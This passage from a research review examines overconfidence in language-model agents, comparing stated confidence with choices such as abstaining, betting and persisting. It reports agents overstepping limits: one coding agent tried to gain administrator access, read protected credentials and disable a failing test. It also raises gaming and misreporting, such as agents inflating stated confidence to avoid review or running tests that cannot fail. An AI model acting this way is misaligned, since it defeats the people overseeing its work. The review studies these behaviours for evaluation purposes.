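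In the original experiment, a short instruction to judge, before acting, whether the answer could be known cut the full-panel rate from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of the same length to be thorough cut it only to 47.6%. With the full panel, the models judged the answer unknowable 90% of the time, and they almost never gave a forecast after saying so. They could make the right judgment, but it did not guide their choice until a prompt asked for it. Part of the effect may come from consistency, since a forecast would contradict what a model had just written about the answer being unknowable.

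Training can have the same effect. Aggarwal fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. The model then gave no forecasts on the 40 original questions. But the reply format mattered, as in Moon's experiment. In one run, a variant trained on slightly less data forecast on all 48 unpredictable cryptocurrency and weather questions with full panels when the prompt left no room for reasoning. Its probabilities were on average 18.5 percentage points from 50%.

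### Early settling across repeated runs

Researchers could detect premature commitment sooner if they could see an agent settle on an answer before it acted. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this in hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching documents, and compared the hidden states of different runs at the same step.

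Runs whose hidden states were similar at the fourth step tended to take similar numbers of steps. The correlation between this similarity and variation in run length was −0.35. The pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 72B and Phi-3 14B.

Similarity between runs' hidden states measures consistency rather than confidence. Runs that find the same documents will have similar hidden states and behave similarly. The correlation disappeared when Mehta and Datta accounted for the full text each run had retrieved, and it was also absent on the harder half of the questions. Average similarity was 0.93 for questions the model consistently got wrong and 0.90 for those it usually got right, so the measure does not distinguish justified conclusions from mistaken ones.

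A simple instruction can also make an agent more consistent. When Mehta and Datta told the model partway through to commit to a strategy, the lengths of its runs varied 28% less than when they inserted neutral text of the same length, but its accuracy did not improve. They point out that committing is premature only if it prevents the agent from finding or using evidence that would have changed its course, and they did not observe this in their experiments.

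A better test is to give an agent contrary evidence after it has settled on an answer. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* took successful runs on the same kind of question, corrupted one important tool result, and let the agent continue with working tools. Across 3,175 runs with three models, agents usually recovered, mostly without comment, and 87.5% of the judged runs still reached the right answer. The agents therefore did not usually refuse to revise, at least on questions they had already answered correctly.

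### When persistence is reasonable

An agent should continue with a task if the chance of success, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds the penalty for the remaining steps. Suppose finishing is worth 100 points and would take 20 more steps, each of which deducts 1 point. Continuing makes sense if the chance of success is above 20%, however many steps the agent has already taken. If only 5% of attempts succeed from that position, an agent that continues is acting as if the chance were at least 20%. Its revealed belief is therefore at least 15 percentage points too high, assuming it is trying to maximize its expected points.

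Whether persistence indicates overconfidence depends on what the agent gets if it stops. If further steps carry no penalty and stopping counts as failure, any chance of success above zero justifies continuing, so persistence is almost no evidence of how confident the agent is.

Changing a plan also has drawbacks. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) analyzes an agent whose plan breaks partway through. The agent can repair the plan, make a new one, or give up. Repair is usually best when the damage is small, but it keeps the agent close to the old plan. A new plan can be better, but people or other agents may have relied on the old one.

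Suppose an agent can either replace its plan or repair it. A new plan would be worth 100 points, minus 10 for producing it, and would change eight steps. A repaired plan would be worth 88 points, minus 3 for the repair, and would change two steps. If nobody else depends on the plan, replacing it is better, with a net value of 90 points compared with 85. If other people lose 1 point for every changed step, repairing it is better, with a net value of 83 points compared with 82. In that case, an observer would see the agent keep a plan it would not have chosen if it were starting afresh, and might wrongly call the agent overconfident.

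Tewari also shows that when replanning takes no effort, the only reason to keep an inferior plan is that others depend on it. Language models can often write a new plan with little compute, so an agent working alone has less reason to keep an inferior one. If ten steps each depend on the one before, a failure at a random step means rechecking 5.5 steps on average, compared with one if the steps are independent. Patching a plan piece by piece therefore suggests overconfidence more strongly when its steps form a chain.

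### Agents that keep trying when blocked

Coding agents often keep working after they have learned that they cannot finish. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added obstacles, such as a read-only file system, to solvable repair tasks. For each obstacle, they specified what an agent had to observe to have enough evidence that it needed outside help. They ran eight model configurations with a limit of 80 steps.

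When only outside help could solve the problem, agents gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, but they used up all their steps in 33.5%. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had learned by the fifth step that it lacked permission to edit the source code. It then tried to gain administrator access, to read protected credentials and to disable the failing test, and stopped only when it ran out of steps.

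Many of the agents seem to have persisted because they saw no acceptable way to stop, rather than because they were overconfident about finding a way around the obstacle. When Chen and colleagues added a tool for handing the problem to a person, the share of runs that used up their steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share with attempts at unsafe workarounds after the evidence was available fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Agents that were sure they would succeed should have had little reason to use the tool.

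Before the new tool was added, the agents could already stop by submitting their work and marking it as unverified. The tool made asking for help an explicit option, and its instructions told agents when to use it. That could have changed what they thought the user wanted, or made them more willing to believe they could not fix the problem themselves. The result still shows that a count of wasted steps is a poor measure of confidence when the agent has no obvious way to hand off the work.

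Unlike some other models, Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool, so either overconfidence or a habit of continuing could still explain its behavior. Some obstacles disappeared when the agent tried again, so persisting was the right choice in those cases. Counting every retry as overconfidence would penalize agents for overcoming these obstacles.

Agents can also persist because they cannot find a better approach. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), which tests planning with large collections of tools, describes in its error analysis agents that make some progress, drift away from a workable approach and fail to return to it. They had often already retrieved a tool that would have helped but did not choose it. Such an agent may have little confidence in what it is doing.

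### Sunk costs, past choices and anchors

People sometimes continue a failing project because of what they have already spent on it, which economists call the sunk-cost fallacy. Psychologists use the broader term "escalation of commitment" for persisting with a failing course of action, often one the person chose. People can do either without overestimating the chance of success.

To test an agent for a sunk-cost effect, a researcher can give it the same half-finished task with the same effort remaining, and change only whether the log records a small or large effort so far. An overconfident agent should continue in both cases, while one that responds to sunk costs should continue more often when the past effort is larger. The log with the larger effort must not contain more evidence of failure, because that would be a good reason to give up.

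*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini for escalation of commitment. The model played a financial executive dividing $20 million between two divisions, one of which had received an earlier investment. When that division had since done badly, the model gave it an average of $4.65 million if the model had chosen it earlier and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. People in the original version of this exercise gave most to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

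The results changed when models made the decision in pairs. Pairs that discussed it as equals escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one model was in charge and the other advised. Barkett and colleagues also had the model play an executive who had championed a failing division for over two decades, and it gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. But in the prompt, the executive's stock options depended on the division, and the executive also faced a divorce, a child's college tuition and the risk of losing the job. An executive in that position has reasons to fund the division even without expecting it to recover.

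Older work is less favorable to models deciding alone. *CogBias* (2026) describes a 2024 finding by Malberg and colleagues that language models recommended continuing with failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even when giving up had the higher expected value. The difference may come from the models or the wording of the tasks.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test that can isolate a model's attachment to its own decisions. The prompt presents a past decision and evidence that it was wrong, and the model reports whether it intends to change the decision. One version attributes the decision to the model and the other to someone else. A general reluctance to change course would appear in both versions, so only the difference between them indicates this attachment.

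Another possibility is anchoring, in which an early number or detail influences a later judgment too much. Li and colleagues found a related effect in the shopping experiments when they gave GPT-5.6-Sol two equally important preferences, such as a light laptop and a long battery life, and reversed their order. The agent bought the inspected product that was best on the first-mentioned preference in 45 of 50 attempts with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. The order gave the agent no information about its chance of choosing well, so overconfidence cannot explain why its choices changed.

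### Holding losing investments

Investors tend to sell shares that have gained value and hold those that have lost value, a pattern called the disposition effect. Holding a losing share can look like overconfidence, because the investor may expect it to recover. Longholder CEOs showed almost the reverse pattern, since they held on to options that had already gained value.

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) looked for this effect in simulated markets where 20 or 24 agents traded a single share over 20 rounds. They used 14 models that are now old, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. The agents also forecast the share price in every round, so Ouyang and Sui could check whether optimism explained the trades.

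After adjusting for differences between agents, rounds and markets, Ouyang and Sui found that agents were 3.9 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the price was above their average purchase price. The difference was still 3.3 points after they accounted for the agents' forecasts. Agents that expected higher prices sold less, but their expectations did not explain why they treated gains and losses differently. The forecasts also tended to extend recent price movements, which should have made agents more willing to sell after a fall.

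The evidence that purchase price itself affected the agents' decisions is weaker than it looks. Each agent began with four shares it had not bought, and Ouyang and Sui set the purchase price of these at 14 units, which the agents knew was the share's true value. For an agent that had bought no more shares, a "gain" therefore meant that the share was overpriced, which is a good reason to sell. Accounting for the price forecasts may not fully remove this problem, because an agent can expect an overpriced share to stay overpriced for a while and still prefer to sell it.

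A cleaner test would assign purchase prices at random. Two agents could have the same cash, shares and market history but different recorded purchase prices, 10 units per share for one and 18 for the other. If the price is now 14 and the first agent sells more often, the recorded purchase price is the cause. If both hold their shares and forecast a rise that does not come, overconfidence in their forecasts is a more likely explanation.

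## Whether choices or stated probabilities are the better measure

An agent's choices and its stated probabilities can suggest different beliefs. In Aggarwal's forecasting experiment, models committed to a forecast far more often when they saw a professional-looking panel of data, but the probabilities they stated barely changed. A researcher who has both measures must decide how much weight to give each.

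Whether choices or stated probabilities are the better measure depends on its purpose. Someone choosing which of an agent's patches to review needs a measure that predicts failure, while someone deciding how much freedom to give the agent needs one that predicts its later behavior. For either purpose, the measure should also remain stable when prompts are reworded and be hard for users, developers or the agent itself to manipulate. A measure can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

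### Predicting failure

In one direct comparison, behavior predicted failure better than stated confidence did. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had three models answer the same 100 questions five times each, using tools to search for and read documents. After each run, Mehta asked the model, in a separate request, for its confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows each signal's AUROC for predicting wrong answers.

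| Model | Consistency across runs | Stated confidence | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

An agent does not choose to give different answers in different runs, so its inconsistency can predict failure without showing what it believed. Measuring consistency also fails to detect mistakes that an agent makes every time. In Mehta's larger set of 200 questions, 61% of Claude's errors were on questions where its runs followed at most two different paths.

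Li and colleagues found the opposite in web-research agents. The agents' stated confidence at the end of a run predicted failure well, usually slightly better than agreement across runs did. One possible reason is that Li's agents stated their confidence during the run, while Mehta asked for it afterward in a separate request. The tasks also differed in difficulty, since Mehta's models were right more than 70% of the time, compared with 31% for Li's agents.

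Decisions to abstain are closer to a revealed belief, but they can predict failure poorly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o answered 63.7% of 1,000 factual questions correctly when it had to choose an answer. When it could abstain, it skipped 56.6% of them, but its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%. Its token probabilities distinguished correct from incorrect answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of similar questions.

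The length of an agent's run can mislead in the same way. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 19 coding agents, all of which took more steps on harder tasks. Longer runs can therefore predict failure across a single agent's tasks, but they predict success in comparisons of different agents on the same tasks. A long run may mean that the task is hard or that the agent is thorough.

Sometimes an agent's behavior reveals a failure that its confidence does not. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes a GPT-5.2 agent that had to search for young cats in Seattle. The location field already contained "Columbus, OH", and the agent added "Seattle, WA" without deleting the old text. It kept retyping the location until the run ended at step 16. Its token-level confidence stayed high because each typing action was sensible on its own. Across many runs, observable behavior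 and internal signals complemented each other.

Researchers with access to a model's internal states can do better still. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) found that methods using these states had the best AUROC and Brier score in all nine combinations of model and environment. A single average of token probabilities had the weakest discrimination, while signals based on how those probabilities changed during the run were usually much better.

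### Testing whether models act on their confidence

A measure that predicts failure may still poorly predict what an agent will do. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* by measuring a model's confidence in one conversation and observing its behavior in another. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five of these date from 2024, and newer models may be more consistent.

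Each experiment used one or more of three measures of confidence: the model's stated probability, the relative token probabilities of "T" and "F" when it judged whether a claim was true, and how many of 100 sampled answers matched its default answer.

The researchers first checked that the models understood betting. Each model had $100 to bet on a fair coin in a market that priced heads at either 25% or 75%. In one version, the model had to maximize its average winnings, so the best choice was to bet everything on the underpriced side. In another, it had to maximize the average logarithm of its wealth. The best stake is then a fraction (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) of the bettor's money, where *p* is the probability the bettor gives an outcome and *q* is its market price. With heads priced at 25%, that is (0.50 − 0.25)/0.75, or a third.

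GPT-4o and both Gemini models made the best possible bet in all four versions. GPT-4o mini, Mistral and Llama always chose the right side but got some stakes wrong. Only Gemma chose the wrong side, in two of the four versions.

The models did much worse when they had to supply the probability themselves. Pal and colleagues used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that all opened after the models' training data ended. A model that gave an event a 70% chance when the market price was 45% should have bet that the event would happen. No model bet on the side its own probability favored more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side in most cases.

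Learning from the market price could justify a smaller bet, but not a bet on the opposite side from the stated probability. Someone who moves from 70% toward a price of 45% should still bet on the same side unless they move past 45%. Noise could reverse some bets when the stated probability was close to the price. But random bets would match the stated probability about half the time, and the GPT models' bets matched less often than that, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the mismatch. The sample prompt also contains a worked example of a bet on "Yes", which may have influenced which side the models chose.

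The bets were at least consistent with one another, since the sides each model chose under the two utility functions correlated at about 0.9. A model's earlier bet therefore predicted its next bet better than its stated confidence did, although the two betting prompts were very similar.

Pal and colleagues tested tool use with 400 trivia questions. In one conversation, the models had to answer from memory. In another, they could instead call a search tool, which the prompt described as reliably correct, but only if they were unsure. The researchers sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and checked whether tool use fell as confidence rose, so they did not have to assume a threshold for being unsure. The score ranged from +1, if tool use always fell as confidence rose, to −1, if it always rose.

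Most scores were positive but well below 1. Mistral's searches were almost unrelated to its stated confidence, and Llama's were almost unrelated to its token probabilities. Models often answered without searching even when their measured confidence was close to zero.

In the user-challenge test, a model answered a question and then received a reply such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect". A consistent model should keep its high-confidence answers more often than its low-confidence ones. The table shows how closely the models followed this pattern, averaged over questions on code, facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics.

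| Model | Confidence from token probabilities | Confidence from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | Not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | Not tested |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.59 |

On the factual questions, Llama scored −0.89 when its confidence was measured by token probabilities and 0.64 when it was measured by repeated answers. Its responses to the challenges were the same in both cases, so a poor measure of confidence can make consistent behavior look irrational.

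### Calibration and consistency

Pal and colleagues asked whether better-calibrated models acted more consistently with their confidence. Across eight combinations of experiment and confidence measure, the correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17, ranging from −0.46 for one version of the betting experiment to 0.69 for tool use with stated confidence. Consistency correlated more strongly with task performance, averaging 0.51. These figures are rough because they come from only seven models.

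A weak link is plausible, because an agent can act consistently on poor probabilities or ignore accurate ones.

The comparison of confidence measures tells a similar story.

| Confidence measure | Average ECE | Average consistency with behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Stated probability | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Repeated answers | 0.12 | 0.61 |

Stated probabilities were about as well calibrated as repeated answers but matched behavior less well. However, the researchers used repeated answers only in the user-challenge test with the three open-weight models, while the figure for stated probabilities comes from betting and tool use. Token probabilities allow a fairer comparison with repeated answers because both were measured on the same test and models. They average 0.41 against 0.61 for repeated answers, but most of the difference comes from Llama, and Gemma showed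 the opposite pattern. The study does not show whether repeated answers would match behavior better than stated probabilities on the same test.

Pal and colleagues suggest two explanations for the action–belief gap. The confidence measures may not capture the belief the model uses when it acts. In that case, they argue, researchers should judge a confidence measure both by its calibration and by how well it matches behavior. Alternatively, the measures may be reasonable but the behavior fragile, and a model may not have one fixed level of confidence across tasks. Pal and colleagues think both explanations are partly right.

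Choices could still reveal what a model believes if the measures are faulty, but if the model forms a new judgment for each prompt, a choice reveals only the belief it held in that setting. The betting prompt told each model to form its own estimate before betting, so a researcher could compare the bet with both that estimate and the earlier one. A bet that matched the new estimate but not the earlier one would show that the belief had changed between conversations, while a bet that contradicted the new estimate would show that the model had failed to act on its belief.

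### Stated confidence as readiness to commit

Kumaran instead examined what stated confidence predicts about behavior. The models in that experiment stated their confidence in each answer before they knew they would have to choose between giving it to a user and abstaining.

The *decision–truth gap* is how much better stated confidence predicts whether a model abstains than whether its answer is right, measured as the difference in AUROC. It averaged 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format. The gap for token probabilities was close to zero. For stated confidence, the gap was also positive in 15 of 16 combinations that used reasoning models, such as Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. It remained after Kumaran removed a warning to be careful from the abstention prompt.

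Stated confidence can predict a model's decisions better than it predicts correctness, even when it accurately measures the chance of being correct. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 60% for half its answers and 80% for the rest, and commits only to the 80% answers. Its confidence predicts its decisions with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.62. The decisions follow directly from the stated number, whereas 20% of the answers it commits to are wrong and 60% of those it doesn't commit to are right.

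Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, Kumaran reasoned, the remainder should predict neither the decision nor correctness. It did predict the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. Kumaran also removed the part of the token probabilities that stated confidence could predict, and the remainder predicted both the decision (0.63) and correctness (0.69).

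Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is better understood as a report of the model's readiness to commit to its answer. It still separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but it also partly reflects what the model is about to do. So agreement between an agent's stated confidence and its behavior does not show that either is accurate. An agent may state 90% confidence in a patch and submit it because the same internal state produces both the number and the decision.

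An ordinary mistaken belief could produce the same results, though. If a model wrongly believes an answer is right, its stated confidence and its willingness to commit will both rise, but the answer will be no more likely to be right. Changing the stakes could help separate belief from willingness to commit, because a larger penalty should reduce the willingness without changing the belief. In RiskEval, neither stated confidence nor decisions changed much with the penalty, so the experiment can't separate them.

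Kumaran also looked for the source of this signal inside Gemma 4 31B. Simple classifiers used the model's hidden states from just after it had answered, before it saw the abstention prompt. They predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, and whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. Before the model had answered, the AUROC for predicting abstention was only 0.68. Much of the signal therefore appeared after the model had answered.

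To test whether the signal affects behavior, Kumaran took the difference between the model's average hidden states for 100 high-confidence and 100 low-confidence answers, then removed the part shared with token probabilities. Pushing the model along the resulting direction toward low confidence made it abstain more often. Pushing it toward high confidence had less effect, probably because it rarely abstained anyway.

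*Causal Evidence* reports a much larger effect in Gemma 3 27B, where steering moved the abstention rate between 66.5% and 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions the model answered was 59.2% when it was steered to be most cautious and 53.7% when it was steered to be most confident, so most of the extra abstention was not specific to questions it would have answered wrongly. The researchers built the steering direction partly from the probability the model gave to abstaining, so steering may have changed the choice directly as well as through confidence.

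### High confidence in a game with hidden information

Researchers can check an agent's stated belief at the moment it acts if they know the truth. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) did this with a chess variant in which a player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and capturing the opponent's royal piece wins the game. On each turn, a model gave its move and its probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was, and the software recorded the true location.

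Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures after stating at least 50% confidence that the captured piece was the royal one, and it was right once. Its results were similar in two separate batches of games, at 0 of 22 and 1 of 40. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 such captures, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. These samples are too small to rank most of the models reliably.

Captures are a biased sample of the model's beliefs. A piece may be easy to capture because the opponent is not protecting it, which makes it less likely to be royal. But when Joshi scored every usable turn after the opening, Flash-Lite's probabilities were also worse than an even spread over the opponent's pieces. No method Joshi tested reliably beat an even spread, so the hidden piece may have been almost impossible to find. That makes high confidence harder to justify, because a calibrated model would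 have stated low probabilities.

Flash-Lite also had the worst score in ConfidenceBench, so this may be a general weakness of the model. Joshi argues against this because about 99% of Flash-Lite's excess Brier score at captures came from the high-confidence cases. But squared errors naturally concentrate in those cases, since a wrong prediction at 80% adds 0.64 to the total and one at 10% adds 0.01.

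Flash-Lite's moves revealed little about its beliefs. In 91 captures where it had named at least two possible locations for the royal piece, it captured a piece on one of the named squares only 26% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The prompt limited how many squares it could name, and players also capture pieces for ordinary tactical reasons. In one game, the model gave two squares probabilities of 70% and 20%, captured a piece on a third, and won because that piece was royal. Someone who saw only the move and the result might have thought the model's belief was accurate.

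### Where inflated stated confidence comes from

When a model's stated confidence is too high, part of the cause may be how it produces the number. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied this in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They took wrong answers that the models had given high confidence, replaced each with the correct answer, and asked for confidence again. They then focused on cases where the correct answer *lowered* the model's confidence and traced which internal connections accounted for the change.

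Zhao and colleagues reproduced over 70% of the effect using 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections in each network. Removing those connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' internal preference for high numbers over low ones. The most important components were mainly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same across sets of questions. These components responded to the answer the model had given, largely regardless of whether it was right.

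Weakening the signal from these components improved calibration. On one set of factual questions, Qwen's expected calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.11 and Llama's from 0.57 to 0.02. But Llama's Brier score was best with a milder change, which suggests that the change with the lowest calibration error also removed some useful information.

A model may have better information about its chances than its stated confidence conveys. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) found that Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time on trivia questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.70 for a measure based on token probabilities and 0.84 for a classifier using its hidden states.

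Cacioli tried to improve the stated probabilities by training the model to predict how often it would be right in ten attempts. The planned version failed because it left out questions the model usually got wrong, so almost every training example had high confidence. After Cacioli put those questions back, the AUROC rose to 0.77. The model gave either 5% or 95% almost every time. It was right on 22% of the questions where it gave 5%, and on 77% of those where it gave 95%. Its overall accuracy on trivia also fell by 7.5 percentage points.

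These three models are small, and larger ones may produce confidence differently. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a similar debate about people. In some theories, confidence directly reflects the strength of the evidence behind a choice, while in others people construct it afterward from further cues. Kumaran's results fit the second kind better, and confidence constructed afterward can be wrong even when the evidence behind the answer was informative.

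### Stability and resistance to manipulation

Choices generally seem to change more than stated probabilities when the wording of a prompt changes. One added line made Moon's models abstain on most questions. *Causal Evidence* told models to abstain when their confidence was below a given threshold. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. When the threshold was 100%, 13 of 20 paraphrases of the prompt made it abstain on more than 80% of questions.

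Stated probabilities also change with wording, as Xu and colleagues found when they assigned models different personas. Some are stable only because they are always high, which does not help a user tell good answers from bad ones. In Kumaran's study, for example, Gemma 4 31B stated 100 on more than 98% of one set of questions.

Both measures can be manipulated. A user can make a model abandon an answer by saying it is wrong, without giving evidence. Developers can change the probabilities a model states by training it, as Cacioli did, or change its willingness to gamble, as Buchanan and Foster did. An agent that learns that low confidence triggers a review might state higher probabilities, and one that learns that reviewers reward checking might run tests that cannot fail.

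Choices are harder to fake than stated probabilities when a bad choice has real consequences. An executive who holds stock options to appear confident risks losing money. An agent that accepts a bad bet in a prompt usually loses only imaginary points, so choices lose most of this advantage unless the result affects the agent's training or its ability to finish the task. None of the experiments here trained a model to appear confident and then compared how much its choices and stated probabilities changed.

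### The case for each measure

Stated probabilities are the more practical measure of accuracy. A researcher can compare them with outcomes without knowing what the agent wants. In Joshi's game, the stated probabilities revealed an error that a researcher might have missed by looking only at the moves and results. Stated probabilities are also easy to collect, and a developer can recalibrate them or use them in a program that decides when to act.

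Choices are the better measure for predicting what an agent will do. A company that wants to know whether an agent will delete the wrong files should test it on deleting files, because a calibrated 60% probability that a file is safe to delete does not show whether the agent would delete it. Choices can also help when a model states nearly the same probability every time.

Choices and stated probabilities are not independent tests of overconfidence. If Kumaran is right, the same internal state can raise both an agent's stated confidence and its willingness to act, so agreement between the tests adds less evidence than it seems to. Disagreement can be more useful because it gives the researcher reason to check whether the stated probability, the assumed threshold for acting or the link between them is wrong.

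### Why the studies disagree

Some studies found that models act on their confidence and others found that they do not. The table compares the conditions.

| Experiment | What the model had to weigh | Confidence and choice in the same reply? | Did choices follow confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues, contracts | Fixed gain and loss | Yes | Closely |
| Kumaran, commit or abstain | No stated penalty | No | Partly |
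| Pal and colleagues, search and user challenges | No stated penalty | No | Partly |
| Pal and colleagues, prediction market | A different price for each question | No | Often not |
| Wang and colleagues, RiskEval | A changing penalty | Yes | Not at high penalties |
| Joshi, hidden royal piece | Many tactical aims | Yes | Little sign of it |

Differences between models cannot explain most of this, because the same model can act consistently in one task but not in another. GPT-4o's confidence predicted its abstentions in both of Kumaran's studies, and GPT-4o was among the most consistent models in Pal's user-challenge test. But it usually bet against its own confidence in the prediction market.

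Asking for confidence and choices separately explains some of the disagreement. When Pal and colleagues asked the open-weight models to add a confidence percentage to their first answer, the models' later responses to challenges became more consistent with their repeated answers, by an average of 0.19 on the scale from −1 to +1. The improvement was only 0.01 when the researchers measured confidence with token probabilities. Stating a number may therefore help a model act on its confidence, but it isn't enough by itself, since RiskEval asked for the confidence and the choice in one reply and still found a large gap. In Kumaran's results and Yamin's medical decisions, the two were still linked even though they were asked for separately.

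The stakes explain more. Models followed their confidence fairly well when they only had to act more often as it rose, but did worse when they had to compare it with a price or penalty that changed from case to case. They can make such comparisons in simple cases, since most of the models in Pal's study handled the coin toss and those in Wu's study usually refused a bad gamble. Models seem to struggle when they must judge their own chances and apply the payoffs at the same time.

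*Causal Evidence* supports this explanation. The researchers gave models the required confidence threshold as a percentage, and the models abstained more as it rose. RiskEval gave a penalty instead, so the models had to work out the threshold themselves. But even when Moon's small models had both the threshold and their probability of being right, they largely ignored it, so doing the calculation for a model does not always help.

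A simpler explanation for Joshi's result is that a chess move serves several purposes, only one of which involves the location of the royal piece. Many real agent tasks are similar. A coding agent may run a test because it doubts its patch, because the user asked for the test, or because it always runs tests. A researcher can infer what the agent believes from its choices only by holding those other reasons fixed.

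## Building an agent version of the executive tests

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that applies Longholder or the other executive indicators to AI agents. The design here is so far only a proposal, combining experiments that each cover part of it.

Some published work comes close to an agent version of the executive tests. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) cites Malmendier and Tate but measures models' stated confidence. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models tests that psychologists and economists designed for people. The paper separates preferences from beliefs but does not use the executive indicators.

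Other researchers have put models in charge of simulated companies. An agent in *CEO-Bench* (2026) runs a startup for 500 days, and agents in *CEO Arena* (2026) compete in shared markets for the same length of time. Both measure company performance, which is a poor guide to an agent's confidence. In *CEO Arena*, a fixed set of rules ranked fourth of nine CEOs and never went bankrupt, though it has no beliefs and so cannot be overconfident. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) measures how boldly models move resources within a company, and reports that they made more moderate choices when they engaged more deeply with conflicting advice. But a bold plan can come from good information as well as from overconfidence.

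The most literal version would tell a model that it is a CEO with vested options and record when it exercises them. Its choices would probably show what it expects a CEO to do. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officers (CFOs) behind 6,075 real survey responses and rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. The model averaged 57 and the CFOs 60, and its ratings matched those of individual CFOs reasonably well, especially when it had seen their earlier answers. A model that can imitate executives like this might hold its options because it is playing an optimistic CEO, which would not show whether it overrates its own code. An agent version therefore needs choices about the agent's own work.

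### Matching executive and agent choices

| Executive choice | Agent choice | What the pairing loses |
|---|---|---|
| Holding valuable options into their last year | Risking a result it has already secured to get a better one | The agent has no personal wealth to diversify, so it has no built-in reason to play safe |
| Buying company stock | Staking part of its budget on its own output | The budget is an allowance, and losing it does not make the agent poorer outside the task |
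| Acquiring other companies | Taking on extra tasks that it could decline | No investors react to the decision, and training may have taught the agent to accept requests |
| Being described as confident in the press | Sounding confident to outside readers of its transcripts | Readers see mostly the agent's own words, in a tone that training has shaped |

Researchers have to design payoffs that give the agent a reason to stop, then check how the agent weighs those payoffs. They can't use the 40% and 67% benchmarks from corporate finance, because those assume an executive whose finances depend too heavily on one company.

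To build an agent version of the stock-purchase test, researchers could adapt Todasco's betting game so that agents bet on their own answers. They would need many sessions, because stakes can change for no obvious reason. Qwen 3 Max staked the minimum of one unit on every prediction in the first round of one session, but doubled its money in the first round of another. The predictions were the same, so it seems unlikely that a difference in confidence explains the change.

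Malmendier and Tate's theory clearly predicts that overconfident CEOs will make more acquisitions only when their companies have plenty of cash. Such CEOs overrate target companies, which encourages them to buy, but they are also reluctant to fund a purchase by selling shares they consider underpriced.

Agents could face a similar conflict. An agent that overrates its current task may turn down a worthwhile extra task if both draw on the same budget. Researchers should therefore offer extra tasks when the agent has budget to spare. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes a simulated labor market that could serve as a setting. Each round, 16 jobs are listed and agents bid for them under a limit on how much work they can take.

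Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, came close to running such a test. Six models estimated their chances of solving each of 93 software tasks, and a program turned each estimate into a bid for the work. A model was paid only if it succeeded, and it bore the price of its tokens plus a $2 penalty for failure. If *p* is its chance of success and *c* is the price of its tokens, it breaks even with a bid of

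*b* = (*c* + 2(1 − *p*))/*p*.

These bids can't reveal anything beyond the stated probabilities, because the program calculated them from those probabilities. But if agents chose their own bids, a researcher could use the formula in reverse:

*p* = (*c* + 2)/(*b* + 2).

If an agent bids its break-even price, a bid of 50 cents for a task that will use 10 cents of tokens would then imply that it believes it has an 84% chance of succeeding.

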